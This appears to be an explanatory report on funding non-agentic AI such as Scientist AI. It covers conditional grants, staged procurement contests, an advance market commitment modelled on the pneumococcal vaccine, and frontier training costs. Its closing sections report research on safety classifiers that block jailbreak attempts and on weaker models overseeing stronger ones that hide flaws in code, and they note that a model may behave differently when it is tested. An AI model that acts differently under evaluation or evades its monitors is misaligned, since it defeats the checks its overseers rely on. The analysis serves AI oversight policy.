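A funder that wants a particular design publishes a call describing it, and a panel of experts picks the best proposals. The grant agreement divides the work into milestones. The funder pays in instalments and can stop paying if the researchers depart from the design.

A funding agreement for non-agentic AI could forbid any training that rewards a model for the effects of its answers, and let auditors read the training logs during the project. A customer for a finished model rarely gets such access. Early access would also avoid delays like those of the Orange Book evaluations. However, researchers can fulfil the agreement without producing a result that anyone can use.

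Existing grants for AI safety tend to specify a purpose but not a design. The British-led Alignment Project, for example, offers up to C$1.8 million for research, along with computing time and private venture capital, according to the Government of Canada (2025), a partner in the project. The project supports work that keeps advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. A developer of AI agents could use this work as easily as LawZero could.

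A funder's conditions can reach beyond the projects it pays for. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for this research must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including projects that a company pays for. Under a similar rule for AI, a researcher with one grant that has a non-agency condition would also have to meet that condition in work funded by a grant without it.

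Universities accept the DNA guidelines because they need the money and can still do most of the experiments they want. A ban on building agents would rule out much of what computer science departments now study. Frontier developers could ignore the ban because they do not depend on research grants.

### Competitions that narrow in stages

Pre-commercial procurement is a European method for public bodies to buy research from several competing suppliers. The suppliers first design solutions on paper. The buyer then pays the suppliers with the best designs to build prototypes, and those with the best prototypes to make a small series for testing. Suppliers normally keep the intellectual property, and the buyer gets the right to use the results. To buy the finished product in quantity, the buyer has to hold an ordinary tender.

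Germany is running an AI contest that narrows its field in the same way. In July 2026 SPRIND (2026), its agency for breakthrough innovation, named ten finalists from five countries, who will share up to €125 million. Each can receive up to €3 million in the first stage, and six will go on to a second stage worth up to €8 million each, according to TechCentral.ie. If every team gets the maximum, these two stages will cost €78 million and leave nearly €16 million for each of the last three. The contest aims to create at least three European frontier laboratories, according to the OECD's *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026). It does not require teams to build non-agentic AI.

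A group of health agencies could hold a smaller contest for a system that predicts the results of drug trials. With €60 million, the agencies could pay eight teams €1 million each for a design, four teams €5 million each for a prototype, and two teams €16 million each for a trained system. Auditors would approve the training plans before the second stage and rerun part of the training before the third. About €16 million would go to teams that dropped out, but the later tender would have at least two possible bidders, so it would be easier to defend against a legal challenge.

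The second tender is a drawback for suppliers, because a team can win every stage and still sell nothing. EU law also allows an "innovation partnership", in which the buyer can purchase the result without a second tender if it meets the performance and cost that both sides agreed at the start.

### The promise to buy a pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment goes further by promising money for sales before the product is ready. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. One had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but few children in poor countries received it. Companies had little reason to build factories for those countries, because once a factory was built, buyers could press for a price that covered the cost of each dose but not the cost of the factory.

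Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the commitment took legal effect in 2009. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 per cent of serious infections in the target region and include three particular strains. The 2000 vaccine did not qualify because it lacked two of those three.

A supplier promised to deliver a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the fund in proportion to its part of the target, which was 200 million doses a year. For a supplier that promised q million doses a year, the share was:

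$$\text{subsidy} = \$1.5\text{ billion} \times \frac{q}{200}$$

In 2010 the British company GSK and the American company Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million. The donors paid this only as doses were delivered, adding $3.50 per dose until the money ran out after about 64 million of the 300 million doses. Each company therefore received $7 a dose at first, while it was still paying for its factories, and at most $3.50 afterwards, for an average of at most $4.25 over ten years.

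Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that by then suppliers had developed three vaccines under the scheme and more than 150 million children had received one. They cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. Kremer helped devise this kind of commitment, so he had a stake in its success.

The vaccines save lives, but critics such as the sociologist Donald Light and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected to paying extra for them because GSK and Pfizer had already largely developed them for rich countries. The European Union approved GSK's vaccine in March 2009, before the commitment took effect. The critics argued that donors could have bargained for the same doses at a lower price. Outsiders couldn't easily check this because the companies did not publish their production costs.

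Defenders reply that the commitment was meant to get factories built as well as vaccines invented. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccines with those against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, for which there was no such commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines had different suppliers and supply problems, and donors also spent a lot of ordinary aid on both.

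The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, is the one the commitment is most likely to have helped create. It qualified at the end of 2019 and cost only $2 a dose. But the Gates Foundation had also given grants for its development, so it isn't clear how much the promise of sales added. The precedent is fairly good evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a product that is nearly ready, but much weaker evidence that a commitment can bring about a new invention, which is what a buyer of Scientist AI would need.

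### A commitment for a non-agentic predictor

The figures in the right-hand column below are illustrative. They assume that governments pledge $500 million for a system that predicts whether treatments work.

| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Non-agentic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Safety, and coverage of the required strains | No tools or memory, audited training, and accurate forecasts |
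| Price | $7 a dose at first, then at most $3.50 | $150,000 a year per institution for five years, then at most $50,000 |
| Paid from the fund | $3.50 on about the first fifth of doses | $100,000 a year per institution for five years |
| Quantity | Target of 200 million doses a year | Up to 1,000 institutions |
| Judge | The World Health Organization and an independent committee | A public testing institute and an independent committee |

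The accuracy test could use drug trials whose results are not yet public, so no model could have seen them in training. Judges would score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a trial has a 70 per cent chance of success, a forecast of 70 per cent gets an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 90 per cent gets 0.25. A supplier therefore gains nothing by making its product sound more certain than it should.

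The fund pays per institution because a price per answer would be easy to abuse. The number of children limits how many vaccine doses can be used, but software can answer millions of pointless questions at little cost. With a fixed yearly price, however, an agency could buy the product and leave it unused, as some did with OSI networks. Making each institution pay $50,000 of its own money would discourage this.

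If all 1,000 institutions signed up, the supplier would receive $750 million over five years, or $525 million after running costs of 30 per cent. A company that thought it had a one in four chance of qualifying would value this at about $131 million, and less if it expected to wait years or share the market. To justify spending as much as Canada and Germany have offered LawZero, it would need at least a 41 per cent chance of qualifying. The commitment would therefore work better after grants had paid for the riskiest research. It would not cover a frontier developer's cost of training a separate model, estimated earlier at nearly $900 million a year.

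Canada and Germany have tried something similar with hydrogen. In July 2024 Canada offered up to C$300 million, through a competitive auction, to support exports of clean hydrogen to Germany (Government of Canada, 2024). Germany put up €200 million. The money covers the gap between the cost of producing the first large shipments and the price German buyers will pay (Reevely, 2024, *Canada, Germany seek to kickstart hydrogen shipments with about $600M in subsidies*). Both governments know how to subsidise demand, but neither has reportedly offered to do so for LawZero.

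The hydrogen scheme also shows how slow such arrangements can be. The European Commission approved Germany's part in January 2026 (MLex, 2026), about 18 months after the Canadian announcement. Such a delay would matter more for AI, because hydrogen stays the same while frontier developers would release several new models in that time. A predictor that met a standard written in 2026 might reach the market in 2029, when no hospital would be willing to use it.

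The judges could raise the standard each year to match the best product on sale. That would protect the institutions, but a supplier would no longer know what it had to achieve to get paid. It might be better to fix the safety requirements and let institutions judge usefulness, since the fund pays only when an institution also spends its own money. Because the supplier would have to retrain the model regularly and submit each new version to the auditors, the subsidy in the example runs for five years, whereas the vaccine subsidy came early to pay for factories.

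The safety requirements would be harder to judge than those for a vaccine. A laboratory can measure a child's immune response, but an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. The judges would therefore need to watch the training from the start, which means approving suppliers years before they have anything to sell. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which received C$50 million in the national AI strategy, could do some of this work. But judges from countries outside the scheme would be more credible, because it would be awkward for a Canadian institute to fail a product that Canada had paid to develop.

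### Frontier training costs and the size of a guard

Bengio told the Montreal conference that he wanted Scientist AI to "leapfrog the frontier models". The public money looks small for that purpose. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The research group Epoch AI put the cost of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at roughly $490 million. If costs kept growing at that rate, a comparable run in November 2026 would cost about $1.6 billion, more than seven times what Canada and Germany have offered for all of LawZero's work.

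Other comparisons are similar. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about US$216 million on computing and infrastructure every four or five days, although much of that went to serving customers. SPRIND plans to help each of its three winners raise up to €1 billion, about five times LawZero's public funding, to build a competitive laboratory.

A useful model can cost far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that computing for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, and Scientist AI may need more computing than an ordinary model of the same size because it has to approximate an average over many theories. Still, LawZero could probably afford to train a model of that class several times.

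Whether that would be enough for a guard depends on what it has to guard against. Anthropic has used smaller models, called constitutional classifiers, to block requests for help with dangerous weapons. In its 2025 tests, they reduced the share of attempts to get around the main model's safeguards that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent, and added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. These classifiers look for a known kind of harmful text, whereas a guard for agents has to foresee what an unfamiliar action will do.

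Overseeing an agent is much harder if the agent is more capable than the guard. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker language models overseeing stronger ones in four games. It measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher would normally win ten games out of eleven. At that gap, it estimated that the overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate, but only 10 per cent when it had to find a flaw hidden in computer code. The games are simplified, but a guard for a coding agent faces much the same task as the overseer in the code game.

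A small guard is therefore most promising where the agent's possible actions are few and familiar. Noticing that an FDA agent is about to send a drug company's data outside the agency, for example, takes less knowledge than judging whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. The guard can also withhold any action it can't assess until a person has checked it. If an agency's agents take 10,000 steps a day, the guard withholds 1 per cent of them, and each check takes three minutes, staff will spend five hours a day on checks. With a weaker guard that withholds 10 per cent, they will spend 50 hours, a full day's work for at least six people.
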